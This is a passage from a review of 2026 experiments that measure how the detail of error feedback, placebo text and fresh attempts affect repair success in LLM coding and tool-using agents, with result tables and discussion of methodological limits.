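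In one of the 60 programs, a function that lists the numbers in a tree should join two lists, but the edit made it insert one list into the other as a single element. The agent received one of four kinds of feedback:

- test results only, with the type checker off: a list of failed tests, such as one that returned [[], 5] instead of [5];
- a type error without a location: a conflict between a whole number and a list of whole numbers;
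- a type error with a location: the same conflict, plus the expression at which the checker detected it and its line number;
- a full type error: the same conflict, plus every expression in the chain of inferences behind it, in this case nine, each with its location.

The agent was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open-weight model, running in aider, an open-source coding harness. Aider gave the model the program and the feedback, applied the model's edit, ran the checks again and returned the new result, with at most three retries. Krishnamurthi and Flatt ran ten trials of each program at each level, 2,400 in total. They then repeated the experiment twice with Claude Haiku 4.5, a low-cost commercial model, once with every name in the programs replaced by a meaningless two-letter name.

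| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 33.5% | 92.8% | 62.8% |
| Type error without a location | 41.7% | 93.3% | 54.0% |
| Type error with a location | 47.8% | 94.2% | 65.8% |
| Full type error | 52.8% | 95.7% | 69.7% |

Qwen repaired more programs with each increase in detail. In each of the ten runs, the number of repairs never fell as the message grew across the three levels with a type error. Qwen's successful repairs usually came on its first edit. Krishnamurthi and Flatt infer that a detailed message helps the agent make a correct first guess but does not help it work through several attempts.

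The differences between programs were much larger than the differences between levels. In the tree example, Qwen repaired the program in eight of ten runs when it saw only test results and in two of ten when it saw the full type error. In the paper's counts for the 60 programs, the full error led to more repairs than the one-location error in 25, fewer in 17 and equally many in 18. The paper reports a highly significant upward trend, but its test treats each run of each program as a separate observation. The test therefore supports the trend for these 60 programs but is weaker evidence about new ones.

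Krishnamurthi and Flatt also disclose a bug they found while rechecking their analysis. The type error without a location was supposed to contain no line numbers, but it contained one whenever the next level contained two. In those programs, the experiment compared one location with two instead of none with one. If locations help, the gap of 6.1 points between these levels probably understates how much they help.

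The comparison with test results is harder to interpret because turning off the type checker replaces the type error with a different kind of feedback. Krishnamurthi and Flatt suggest that a type error points to a cause, while a failed test shows only a symptom. The length of the text does not explain the ordering, since trials with test results used about 11,400 input tokens on average, against 7,100 to 7,400 for the trials with type errors, and had the lowest success rate.

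Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired more than nine programs in ten at every level of detail, so the message could make little difference. The programs implement textbook algorithms, and the model's output showed that it often recognised them even without meaningful names. For example, it wrote that one renamed program appeared to implement Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. A model that knows what a program should do can find some faults without the message. With the names replaced, success rates fell by 26 to 39 points and the level of detail mattered more. The type error without a location then led to fewer repairs than test results did, possibly because test results still show what the program should compute, while a conflict between two types gives the model little to search for among meaningless names.

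### Location and alternatives

Each step in the type-error experiment added more of the same kind of information, but a validator, the program that checks an agent's action, can also report what would have been acceptable. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested the value of this information separately. The experiment used 50 small text adventure games generated with TextWorld, in which a player types commands to move and handle objects. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and the validator played it from the start of the game. If a command was not possible at that point, the model received feedback and wrote a new plan, up to four plans in total.

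In one game the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The second command failed because the chest was already open. The original error message was "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state", with commands numbered from zero. A second condition gave the position and text of the failed command. The other two conditions also listed up to 12 commands that the game would have accepted at that point, one in prose and the other as JSON, a structured format with named fields.

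| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B: games solved of 50 | Of these, with the first plan | Llama-3.1-8B: games solved of 50 | Of these, with the first plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 14 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Position and failed command | 18 | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| Position, failed command and alternatives, in prose | 35 | 9 | 29 | 6 |
| Position, failed command and alternatives, in JSON | 36 | 9 | 29 | 7 |

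The models wrote their first plans without feedback, so only games solved after a failed first plan can show the effect of feedback. With the original message, Qwen solved six such games and Llama solved two. With the position and the failed command, they solved seven and one. The list of alternatives raised these numbers to 26 or 27 for Qwen and 22 or 23 for Llama, depending on the format. The JSON record did not clearly increase the number of games solved, although both models used somewhat fewer calls with it.

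This result is consistent with the benefit of locations in the type-error experiment. The original TextWorld message already contained the number of the failed command, and the model could read that command in its own plan, so the second condition added almost no new information. In a program of a hundred lines, by contrast, a line number saves the model from searching for the error.

Extra attempts did little to help agents that had only the original message. Ray and Goyal varied the number of plans allowed in a subset of 15 games. With the original message, Qwen solved five games when it could write two plans and four when it could write eight. With the alternatives in JSON, it solved eight and 12. These models decoded greedily, so they might have repeated themselves, but Qwen still did better with the JSON record when it sampled its plans. In each of three repetitions of 20 games, it solved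 five or six with the original message and 14 to 16 with the JSON record.

The models may have benefited from the list without understanding why their commands had failed. In the example, the command failed because the chest was already open, but none of the four messages included this cause. The model could have inferred it from the list, which included a command to close the chest. But the list also included the command it needed, "take spork from type 4 chest", and the model used that command in its next plan. Since each game could be won in two steps, the list would often have included the winning command. Leaving that command out would show whether the models learned anything else from the list.

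### The cost of knowing only that something failed

Engineers control commercial chip-design programs with scripts, and whether a script is correct often depends on the current state of the design. *Run, Read Back, Refine* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 449 scripting tasks in four of these programs. The agent, which used the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, could search the documentation and run its code. The experimenters varied only what it saw after each run: nothing, a verdict of pass or fail, or the full output, which included printed text, error traces and the state of the design.

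| Result of running code | Tasks solved | Tool calls per task | Time per task | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.8% | 16.6 | 274 s | 4,000 |
| Pass or fail | 71.9% | 43.2 | 682 s | 13,500 |
| Full output | 76.5% | 25.6 | 550 s | 11,500 |

When the agent could run code but saw no output, it solved 68.8% of tasks, about the same as the 68.6% it solved when it could not run code at all. Showing it only the verdict added about three percentage points, and showing it the rest of the output added another 4.6.

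The agent that received only a verdict also did the most work. It made 69% more tool calls and took 24% longer than the agent with full output, yet it solved fewer tasks. Liu and colleagues explain that an agent told only that its code failed has a reason to continue but doesn't know what to change, so it tries variations blindly. An agent that gets no feedback doesn't learn that its code has failed and stops early. The agent with the least information therefore did the least work, so the amount of work is a poor guide to the quality of feedback unless the success rate is also reported.

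The four programs also differ in how much their normal error output contains. In Empyrean Aether, which engineers script in a form of Python, 88.6% of the non-empty error logs had a line number, and the median log was 262 characters long. In Cadence Virtuoso, which uses a language called SKILL, only 0.2% had a line number, and the median was 67 characters. The experimenters rewrote almost every Aether task for Virtuoso, so the tasks for the two programs matched. Full output improved on the bare verdict by 7.9 points in Aether but by only 1.9 in Virtuoso. This is consistent with the benefit coming from the contents of the output, although the languages differ in other ways and the SKILL results varied considerably between runs.

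Many failures in SKILL were timeouts. The agent executed code a median of 23 times in runs that timed out and four times in successful runs. Liu and colleagues conclude that it rewrote its code by brute force when it didn't know which line to repair. Of the 73 timed-out runs, 61 were on tasks that the agent solved in another run. But about half of the code executions in the timed-out runs hit a separate 150-second limit, so slow code contributed to the timeouts, as well as poor error messages.

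On the Aether tasks, Liu and colleagues also tried returning the result of the previous run instead of the current one. The agent solved 73.0% of tasks, compared with 73.4% when it saw no output and 82.5% when it saw the full output from the current run. The late feedback contained as much text as normal feedback and described real events, but it described the wrong action, and the agent evidently gained nothing from it.

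### Hiding old errors

An agent on a long task accumulates more text than its model can use well, so many harnesses remove old tool results from the transcript. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching a document collection and opening pages. The harness kept the results of the last five turns and replaced older ones with a placeholder, except for error messages, which it kept permanently.

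One ablation removed the exception for old errors, so they disappeared along with other old results. On 100 questions from the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark, the share of page-opening calls that failed rose from 18.6% to 22.6% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 20.4% to 24.6% for Qwen3.5-9B. Replacing exact web addresses with page titles, which forced the agents to work out which page a title referred to, caused an increase of about the same size.

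Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to agents losing the feedback they need to recover from a malformed call. This explanation does not quite fit their design, because the agents could still see and respond to any error from the last five turns. The agents lost only the record of older errors. It seems more likely that this record had kept them from making similar mistakes later.

The harness never removed the calls themselves, so a masked failure left the failed call in the transcript with no sign that it had failed, much like the neutral acknowledgement in Gumaan's experiments. In most of Gumaan's models, the notice of failure did not reduce repetition. Here, models with 4 and 9 billion parameters failed more often without it, which is consistent with the positive corrective gains that Woo and colleagues measured in models of at least 3 billion parameters. The evidence is indirect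 because the failure rate includes failed page openings that did not repeat an earlier call. The four-point difference on 100 questions appeared in both models, but it could be partly chance. The comparison does not show whether the agents answered fewer questions correctly.

Removing other old tool results usually helped the same kind of agent. The largest gain in accuracy was 11.7 points, for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with a strong search engine. Tool results made up more than 85% of the transcript text, and the models' attention to most of it was low after one turn. So the harm from hiding errors is not a general effect of shortening the transcript.

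### When detail added little

The results of *FeedbackEval* fit less well with the idea that more information is better. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five models a faulty Python function, a description of what it should do and one of six kinds of feedback, and asked for a corrected version. The 572 tasks ranged from short exercises to bugs from real software projects. The models, from 2024 and 2025, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4 and Qwen2.5-72B. In the main experiment, each model had one attempt at each correction, so the experiment tested a single response to feedback, not a full agent loop.

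| Feedback | Functions repaired, average of five models |
|---|---|
| Several kinds combined | 63.6% |
| Review by a model that had seen the correct solution | 62.9% |
| Test results | 57.9% |
| A fixed sentence that the code is wrong | 53.1% |
| Report from a code-analysis tool | 49.2% |
| Review by a model that had not seen the solution | 48.8% |

The models repaired more than half of the functions when the only feedback was a fixed sentence with no information about the fault. Test results raised the repair rate by less than five points, and a review based on the correct solution raised it by about ten. The models could find many faults by comparing the code with its description, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with textbook algorithms. Xu and Wu observed the same in tool calls, where the text of the error hardly mattered if the agent could see the fault in its own call.

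Two kinds of detailed feedback, code-analysis reports and reviews by a model that had not seen the solution, did worse than the fixed sentence. The reports came from tools such as pylint, which find syntax errors, unused variables and poor style. Most of the faults in the study were logic errors that these tools cannot detect, so the reports often directed the model to something other than the fault. In one example, a function call had too many arguments. The report mentioned unused arguments, and the model made a partial correction that left the error in place. The review led to a complicated revision that also missed the error. The traceback from the failed test showed the mismatch, and the model removed the extra argument.

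The code-analysis report did worse than the fixed sentence on the bugs from real projects (34.9% against 43.5%) but slightly better on the short exercises (81.4% against 79.6%). Dai and colleagues did not test giving the models no notice of failure, so their study can't show how much the fixed sentence itself contributed.

In a second experiment, the models had three attempts and received new feedback of the same kind after each one. After the first attempt at the short exercises, the five models scored on average 3.0 points higher with test results than with the fixed sentence, and after the third the gap was 6.0 points. On the tasks from real projects, the gap grew from 5.6 to 7.4 points. Test results describe the latest version of the code, while the fixed sentence never changes. In this respect the result agrees with TextWorld, where extra attempts helped mainly when the models learned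 something new from each failure.

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, found no effect of more detailed error messages, but their study was unlikely to detect one. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the two small models in which Gumaan had found that the wording of an error made almost no difference to repetition. The agent had to diagnose faults in a simulated software system. One condition gave it a formal description of each tool, and another added structured error messages that identified the faulty field in a rejected call. The agent solved no tasks in either condition, so the success rate could not reveal a benefit. It averaged 3.72 invalid calls per run in both, and the other two failure counts were also identical to two decimal places. The model may have ignored the structured messages, but the figures would also be identical if it had never received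 them.

Feedback also cannot help when the check misses the fault. Ray and Goyal tried their method on 15 programming exercises, with only one test visible to the agent. Qwen's first answer to every exercise passed the visible test, so the agent never received any feedback, even though one answer failed the hidden tests.

### Following a hint or reasoning from a cause

A difference in success rates does not show which action changed. The type-error experiment comes closest to measuring the next action, because successful agents usually needed only one edit, but its results classify edits only as right or wrong. Agents can also get the missing information another way. When Liu and colleagues removed the documentation search, the share of Aether runs in which the agent asked the program itself for documentation rose from 49.0% to 86.7%. The 9.1-point fall in the success rate does not show this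 change in behaviour.

A higher success rate doesn't show whether the agent reasoned from the cause in the message or followed an instruction in it. A full type error message is more likely than a short one to include the faulty expression, so a model could do better with it just by checking each expression the message lists.

In the master's thesis *How the Temperature Sweep Can Help Design Compiler Diagnostics*, Deo (2026) tried to separate these two uses. A compiler translates a program into instructions for the processor. Some compilers can also rewrite a loop so that the processor handles several values at once, which makes the loop run faster. If the compiler can't do this safely, it issues a message with the reason and sometimes a recommendation. Deo asked Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B to change 62 loops so that the compiler could speed them up. The model succeeded in 5.48% of attempts without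 the compiler's message and in 15.15% with it. The message improved the success rate on ten loops, reduced it on four and made no difference on the other 48.

One message reports that the compiler cannot prove it is safe to reorder floating-point calculations, and recommends an instruction that allows the reordering. The model inserted this instruction in all 100 trials. This raised the success rate because the recommendation was correct, but the model didn't need to understand why the order of the calculations matters.

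Another message correctly explains that one step of the loop depends on data that another step changes, but it recommends an instruction that does not work on any of the loops in the collection. When the model chose its words with little randomness, this message lowered its success rate by 1.3 points compared with no message. Deo removed the bad recommendation, described the dependence more precisely and advised splitting the loop in two. The improved message raised the success rate by 14.1 points over no message. Deo changed the recommendation and the explanation together, so the experiment does not show which change was responsible.

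To distinguish the two uses more generally, Deo varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. Deo reasoned that a model follows explicit instructions most closely at a low temperature and finds its own solutions more often at a high one. A message that helps most at a low temperature would therefore work through its recommendation, and one that helps more at a higher temperature would work through its explanation. The results cast doubt on this rule, because the message about reordering calculations also counted as a good explanation, although the model always carried out its recommendation. Deo attributes this to the runs without the message, which did worse as randomness increased.

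The thesis's best evidence that the model reasons from a cause comes from a message with no recommendation. The message gives only the reason the compiler cannot speed up a loop, which is that the loop may stop early and also writes to memory. The model often solved the problem by splitting the loop in two, with one loop checking when to stop and the other writing. This message raised the success rate by about five points at the low temperature. But splitting a loop is a standard technique, so the model could have associated it with this kind of message without working out why it applied.

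## Comparing feedback with placebo text and fresh attempts

An agent that succeeds after reading an error message might have succeeded without it. Ablations by level of detail compare one message with another, but they do not show what the same agent would achieve by trying again. Two other controls, fresh attempts and placebo text, address this. Most researchers who use them study program repair, because replacing a failed program with a new attempt only requires generating more text.

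### Why a better second attempt proves little

A retry with feedback gives the model another attempt, a longer prompt that usually contains its failed attempt, and information about the failure. Any of these could change the success rate.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving any task on each independent attempt. Of 100 tasks, it would be expected to solve 20 on the first attempt and 16 of the remaining 80 on the second, for a total of 36. The expected total is about 49 after three attempts and 67 after five. If a developer shows the model its errors before a second attempt and the success rate rises from 20% to 36%, the developer therefore has no evidence that the model used them. If the rate rises only to 30%, showing the errors has done harm, because a fresh attempt without them would have raised it to 36%.

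Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the developer can't calculate this baseline from the first success rate. If the model has a 40% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the other half, it still solves 20% at the first attempt, but only 32% within two attempts and 46% within five. The developer has to run the fresh attempts and count how many tasks they solve.

Many studies of repair do not include this control. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Reichmann, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested several repair tools with Gemma-4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, allowing up to ten repairs per task. The first three or four repairs produced most of the gain. This helps in choosing a repair limit, which was the study's purpose, but the success rate of independent attempts flattens in the same way, because each attempt leaves fewer and harder tasks. The models ran at a low temperature of 0.2, where fresh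 attempts would have been very similar to each other, so the feedback may have contributed more than it does in the example above, but the study cannot show how much.

### What each control holds constant

Blind resampling shows the model nothing about its earlier failure, while placebo feedback usually leaves the failed attempt in the prompt. The placebo can be a bare notice that the program was wrong, or general advice formatted like a real list of failed tests.

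When every condition gets the same number of attempts, the difference between feedback and placebo estimates what the feedback's content adds. The difference between placebo and blind resampling shows the effect of giving the model its failed attempt and extra text. The difference between feedback and blind resampling helps developers decide whether to show the model its failure at all.

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) set the temperature to 0.8 for all retries because greedy decoding would return the same program on every fresh attempt.

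Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, describe with information theory how much a message could contribute. Let L be the faulty line, τ the full record of the program's run, y the value it returned and b the verdict of pass or fail. The line determines the run, the run determines the value and the value determines the verdict, so

I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ)

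Here I(L; b) is the mutual information between the line and the verdict, meaning the average number of bits by which the verdict reduces uncertainty about the line. A verdict carries at most one bit, whereas finding one line among 32 equally likely ones takes five bits. A placebo that reports only the failure keeps the verdict and removes the rest of the message. The inequality limits what the model could learn from a message, but experiments are needed to find out whether it learns anything.

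### Self-repair against extra samples

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala et al., 2023) compared showing models their own errors with drawing more samples. Code Llama with 13 billion parameters, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote programs for HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and APPS, a set of interview and competition problems. When a program failed its tests, the model read the error, explained what was wrong and wrote a repair. The baseline was the same number of programs written independently.

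Self-repair often did no better than the baseline of independent samples, especially with few attempts. GPT-4's largest relative gain in pass rate on APPS was 8%. GPT-3.5 already solved most HumanEval tasks, and its largest gain there was 3%. The split between new programs and repairs also mattered. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each failure once, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 independent samples. When it wrote two programs and tried ten repairs of each, the rate was 0.97 times that of 22 independent samples. Starting with ten different programs made it more likely that at least one was close to correct.

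The experiment also showed that feedback from people can help GPT-4 much more than its own feedback does. Sixteen programmers explained what was wrong with 40 programs that GPT-4 had written. With these explanations, 52.6% of GPT-4's repairs passed the tests, compared with 33.3% with its own. Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be clearly inaccurate, against 7 of the 80 written by people. Both conditions used the same failed programs, so the difference must come from the explanations.

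The comparison with fresh samples tested the failed program, the error message and the explanation together. Later researchers have tested them separately, added placebos and checked whether the result depends on model size.

### Separating the failed program from the facts about it

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested three small code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, two from the Qwen2.5-Coder family and one from DeepSeek-Coder. The tasks came from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many tests to two existing sets of Python exercises. İşcan selected 290 task-model pairs from those where eight earlier samples had all failed the basic tests.

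In each condition the model had four attempts per unit. It solved the unit if at least one program passed both the basic tests and the additional tests, which no prompt contained. The conditions differed in what İşcan added to the task description:

- nothing (blind resampling);
- the model's best failing program so far and an instruction, "Your solution failed the tests. Write a corrected, different solution.";
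- up to six executed facts, each giving an input on which a program had failed and the correct output, without the program;
- the program, the instruction and the executed facts;
- the same program and instruction with a placebo, in which general requirements replaced the facts, one for one.

In a later run, İşcan tested the instruction alone, to separate its effect from that of the program.

| Added to the task description | Average prompt length (characters) | Units solved of 290 |
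|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 406 | 26 |
| Program, instruction and executed facts | 1,483 | 26 |
| Instruction alone | 478 | 23 |
| Executed facts alone | 655 | 15 |
| Program, instruction and placebo | 1,476 | 11 |
| Program and instruction | 1,290 | 8 |

İşcan compared conditions by counting discordant pairs, the units solved under only one of the two. The models solved 25 units only with blind resampling, which starts afresh, and 7 only when shown the failing program, a net advantage of 18 for blind resampling. The instruction explains little of this, since the models solved just three fewer units with the instruction alone than with nothing, a difference that could be chance. The harm appeared when the failing program was included, but İşcan notes that the program also made the prompt about three times as long and that the experiment can't separate the two effects.

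Adding the executed facts to the program recovered the loss. Compared with the program and instruction alone, the models solved 21 units only with the facts and 3 only without them, a net gain of 18. The facts also beat the placebo by 22 to 7. The placebo comparison is the study's cleanest test of content, because both prompts contained the same program, instruction and number of bullet points, and were almost equally long on average. The wording still differed, and the facts contain correct outputs, which give the model information about the task as well as about its mistake.

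When shown the program and the facts, the models solved 26 units, the same number as with blind resampling, which hid the failure. Each condition solved 20 units that the other missed. This need not mean that they suit different tasks, because two runs of blind resampling would also solve partly different units, since the chance of solving any one was low. İşcan does not claim that the two methods are equivalent.

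The facts alone did worse than no facts, with 15 units against 26, and showing these models the program without the facts also did harm. Plausibly, a model shown its own program stays close to it, and the facts help it find what to change. A model that sees only the facts has no program to change and may be misled by a few examples.

The advantage of the facts over the placebo did not hold when İşcan ran the conditions on 60 units outside the main selection. Fresh attempts and the combination of program and facts each still beat the bare program, but by only one unit. Three units were solved only with the placebo, and one was solved only with the facts. These four discordant pairs are too few to overturn the main result, but they don't support it either.

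A larger follow-up weakened the result further. In the main data, the program and facts did best on units where the model's earlier program already passed at least a third of the basic tests. İşcan tested 69 such units with new samples. The program and facts solved six more units than blind resampling, which could be chance, and only one more than the placebo. Replacing the facts with a record of what the program returned or which errors it raised gave a net gain of three units over blind resampling and one over the placebo. İşcan had not registered these follow-ups in advance. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) extended the test to learning from errors, through prompts or through further training of models of the same size. Training on a small set of errors produced no gain that the errors' content could explain.

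### How the result changes with model size

Verma ran a similar comparison on all 378 tasks of MBPP+, using the 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. Each model first answered with greedy decoding and could retry up to eight times after a failure. The placebo showed the model its failed program and a notice that the program was incorrect. The feedback condition added the failing input, the expected value and the value the program returned. Another condition also asked the model to write a diagnosis before its new program.

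| Condition | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Blind resampling | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and placebo | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Failed program, test output and diagnosis | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The smallest model gained 12.2 points over its first attempt with test output and 18.3 points with blind resampling, so it did 6.1 points worse with feedback than with resampling. In a study without fresh attempts, the 12.2-point gain would have looked like a benefit of feedback. At 7 billion parameters, the conditions were too close to separate. Test output never beat the placebo by a significant margin, and its largest advantage was 2.6 points, at 3 billion parameters. Verma scored the programs on the same tests that supplied the examples in the feedback, which should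 have favoured feedback.

İşcan found an effect of feedback content in the main sample, and Verma did not. The studies used different placebos and tasks, and İşcan kept only tasks that eight earlier samples had failed to solve. But both found that small models do worse when they see their failed program without information about the fault.

Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, a tendency to stay close to an earlier answer. After seeing their failed program, the models wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. Gumaan's copying term describes a similar tendency in tool calls. To check whether any additional code would distract the models, Verma placed two solved examples from other tasks before the first attempt. They had no significant effect, so length alone probably doesn't explain the harm. However, unlike the failed programs,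 the examples were correct, and the models read them before writing anything of their own.

The pattern also appeared in DeepSeek-Coder, where the placebo scored 13.8 points below blind resampling at 1.3 billion parameters and 4.5 points below it at 6.7 billion. Storing the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at higher precision did not remove the loss. Across the six model versions, the loss was smaller when the model's first attempts were better, with a correlation of 0.96. Verma concludes that anchoring does less harm when the model has a better program to stay close to.

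Part of this correlation comes from how the loss is measured. Verma expresses it as a share of all tasks, but a retry can only affect tasks that the model failed at first, and better models fail fewer. As a share of failed tasks, the loss was about 14% to 18% in the four weakest versions, 11% in DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 7% in Qwen 7B. These figures still support a smaller penalty in stronger models, but the decline appears only in the last two models.

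### Fresh attempts against richer feedback in larger models

If the penalty disappears with model size, informative feedback might beat fresh attempts in larger models. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (Jha, 2026) tested one form of this idea on models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. Fault localisation estimates which lines of a program are wrong by comparing the lines that run in failing tests with those that run in passing tests. Jha removed the most suspicious lines and asked the model to fill the gap. For the placebo, Jha removed an equally long stretch of code elsewhere. Under blind resampling, the model wrote a whole new program. Each condition had 16 attempts.

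On 177 failed programs from three models, 10.1% of fresh programs passed the tests, compared with 4.3% of edits to the suspicious lines and 1.1% of edits to random lines (the placebo). Editing the suspicious lines solved 11 programs that the placebo missed, while the placebo solved one that those edits missed, so the location probably mattered. Jha regards this as only suggestive because the difference was not significant in any single model. Fresh attempts solved 40 programs that editing the suspicious lines missed, and missed 3 that it solved. This difference was clear in two of the three models and, in a separate run, in Mistral-Small-24B, but not in Gemma-4-26B.

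In 48.9% of localised edits, the model reproduced the removed lines exactly. Excluding all attempts that changed nothing narrowed the difference to 8.5% against 11.3%, but did not eliminate it. Removing five lines instead of one did not eliminate it either. The model never read a test result and had to keep the rest of its program, so the experiment tested a way of restricting edits. It did not test whether a model could use the location if it were free to rewrite everything.

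The tests often provided no information about the failure. Of the 488 failed programs Jha collected, 212 passed every test an ordinary agent could see and failed only hidden ones. The visible tests gave a usable location for only 44. The 177 programs in the main comparison came from a stronger set of tests that an agent in real use would not have.

Adnan and Kuhn gave the model more information and left it free to rewrite the program. They used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and returned the failed program with a trace, written as comments, of each variable's value as the program ran. They tested only tasks on which an ordinary repair loop had failed after six programs, ending with a wrong answer rather than a crash. Each model then got either six independent attempts or a new repair loop of up to six attempts. In the new loop, the model received a trace whenever it gave a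 wrong answer on a visible input.

On BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, models solved 299 of 1,014 tasks with traces and 227 with fresh attempts. (The paper's abstract gives the rate with traces as 26.7%, not 29.5%.) The lead from traces grew with model size, from 93 tasks against 84 at 7 billion parameters to 58 against 34 at 72 billion. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that a capable model tends to repeat the same wrong program on a fresh attempt, so it gains more from new information. On HumanEval, models solved 21 of 40 tasks with traces and 20 with fresh attempts. On LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic problems, they solved 29 of 449 tasks with fresh attempts and 22 with traces, a difference that could be due to chance. Adnan and Kuhn argue that a trace helps fix a slip in the code but not a misunderstood problem or a wrong algorithm.

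This is the strongest result for feedback against fresh attempts in these studies, but the experiment had no placebo. The trace reduced the share of identical resubmissions on BigCodeBench from 28% to 8%, and other changes to the prompt might have done the same. The set also contained, by design, only tasks that the ordinary loop had failed, so the experiment cannot show how ordinary error messages compare with fresh attempts. Giving the model traces for all the failing tests instead of one reduced the number of solved tasks from 299 to 261.

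*Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) tested the effect of outdated traces, which describe an older version of the program. It asked models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to revise programs, including correct ones. Of 135 correct programs, the larger model broke 34 when it saw an outdated trace of a failure, 4 when the trace was current, and 17 in the control condition. The paper attributes the damage in the control condition to the pressure to edit that a long prompt creates. The difference between 34 and 17 was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. About half of the damage thus appeared without the outdated trace, so a comparison with the current trace alone would have overstated the outdated trace's effect.

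### When an agent cannot start again

Blind resampling suits code generation because a failed program has no lasting effects. An agent's actions often change its environment, for example by deleting a file, sending a message or making a payment, and a fresh attempt starts from that changed environment. An agent that forgets its first attempt may send the message twice. In a simulated environment, the experimenter can save the state before the failed action and restore it, as Xu and Wu did to compare error texts, but developers can rarely do this for an agent that acts on other people's systems.

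Restarting also discards the agent's progress. Suppose each step of a long task succeeds with 98% probability. A fresh run gets through the first 29 steps without a failure only about 56% of the time, so an agent that fails at step 30 has good reason to continue from there. A fair comparison would return the agent to the state just before the failed step, hide the failure and let it choose again.

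*Repair or Resample?* (2026) makes a similar comparison in systems where several language models work together. It found that a failure depends on the history of the run as well as on the task, so a successful full rerun may never have encountered the original problem. The experimenters therefore replayed the recorded history up to a chosen point and regenerated the rest. According to Jha's summary, interventions guided by a failure's symptoms repaired 20.2% of 536 failures, compared with 6.9% for unguided reruns. Guidance did better than a fresh attempt here, the opposite of Jha's own result.

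Agents may also have more to gain from feedback than models that write short programs. The description of a programming exercise usually contains what the model needs to solve it, so a fresh attempt starts with nearly all the useful information. The agent that tries to read settings.yml cannot tell from its instructions that the file is called settings.yaml. Fresh attempts from the same prompt will keep failing unless one happens to list the folder, while a single informative error message could give the correct name. The ties and losses that small models showed in program repair therefore do not imply that agents gain as little from error messages in environments they have to explore.

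## Retrying, correcting or stopping according to the kind of error

When an error message contains the correct file name, the agent should correct its call. After other errors, it should repeat the same call or stop. Several experiments test whether agents distinguish these cases, and whether a plain signal of failure affects them more than a description of its cause.

### Three kinds of error

Woo and colleagues sort errors by what the agent should do next. A transient error should clear by itself. If a flight-status service answers with HTTP 503, the web's code for a temporarily unavailable service, the agent should send the same call again. A fixable error comes from the call itself. If an editing tool rejects an edit because the argument `old_string` is empty, the agent should fill in the argument and call again. An unrecoverable error has a cause that the agent can't remove. If a data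 service answers with HTTP 403 because it requires an access token that the agent doesn't have, the agent should stop and tell the user. Some errors, such as a missing file, have no single right response, and Woo and colleagues label them ambiguous.

The right response to an error also depends on what the agent was doing and which tools it has. An agent can safely repeat a flight lookup after a 503, but repeating a payment after a timeout may charge the customer twice, because the first payment may have gone through. An agent can recover from an expired login only if it has a login tool, as the agents in Xu and Wu's experiment did.

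### Why the next move is a stricter test than success

Suppose a benchmark contains 100 failures, of which 60 are transient, 20 fixable and 20 unrecoverable. An agent that repeats every failed call responds correctly to 60 of them without using the error messages, while an agent that always stops responds correctly to 20. If most of the errors were unrecoverable, the agent that always stops would score higher.

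Counting finished tasks is an even weaker measure, because a rote agent can finish many of them with its habitual fallbacks. An agent that honestly reports an unrecoverable error also gets no credit, because the task can't be finished.

The stricter test puts the agent in the same situation with each kind of error and scores its next move separately for each kind. An agent that always makes the same move can score 100% on one kind but close to zero on the others, so only an agent whose move depends on the message can do well on all three. That agent may still be relying on association, such as linking "Too Many Requests" with a retry, so a high score does not prove that it represents the obstacle.

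### The same error text in two places

Woo and colleagues ran this test on 60 invented scenarios in which a model looked up flights, orders, parcels and similar records with read-only tools. In separate conversations, the same lookup failed with a transient, a fixable or an unrecoverable error. The models decoded greedily. The experimenters kept the error text fixed and varied where it appeared. In one version, the error stayed in the tool result, as it does in ordinary agent loops. In the other, they removed the failed call and its result from the transcript and restated both in a note at the end of the user's request. They tested each version with and without a sentence stating the right kind of response.

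The table gives the share of correct next moves without guidance. The first figure in each cell is for the error in the tool result and the second for the error in the note.

| Model | Transient: repeat | Fixable: correct | Unrecoverable: stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37%, 100% | 48%, 100% | 100%, 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0%, 100% | 2%, 95% | 100%, 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98%, 100% | 98%, 92% | 2%, 0% |
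| Gemma 4 12B | 12%, 95% | 80%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30%, 100% | 13%, 100% | 100%, 93% |
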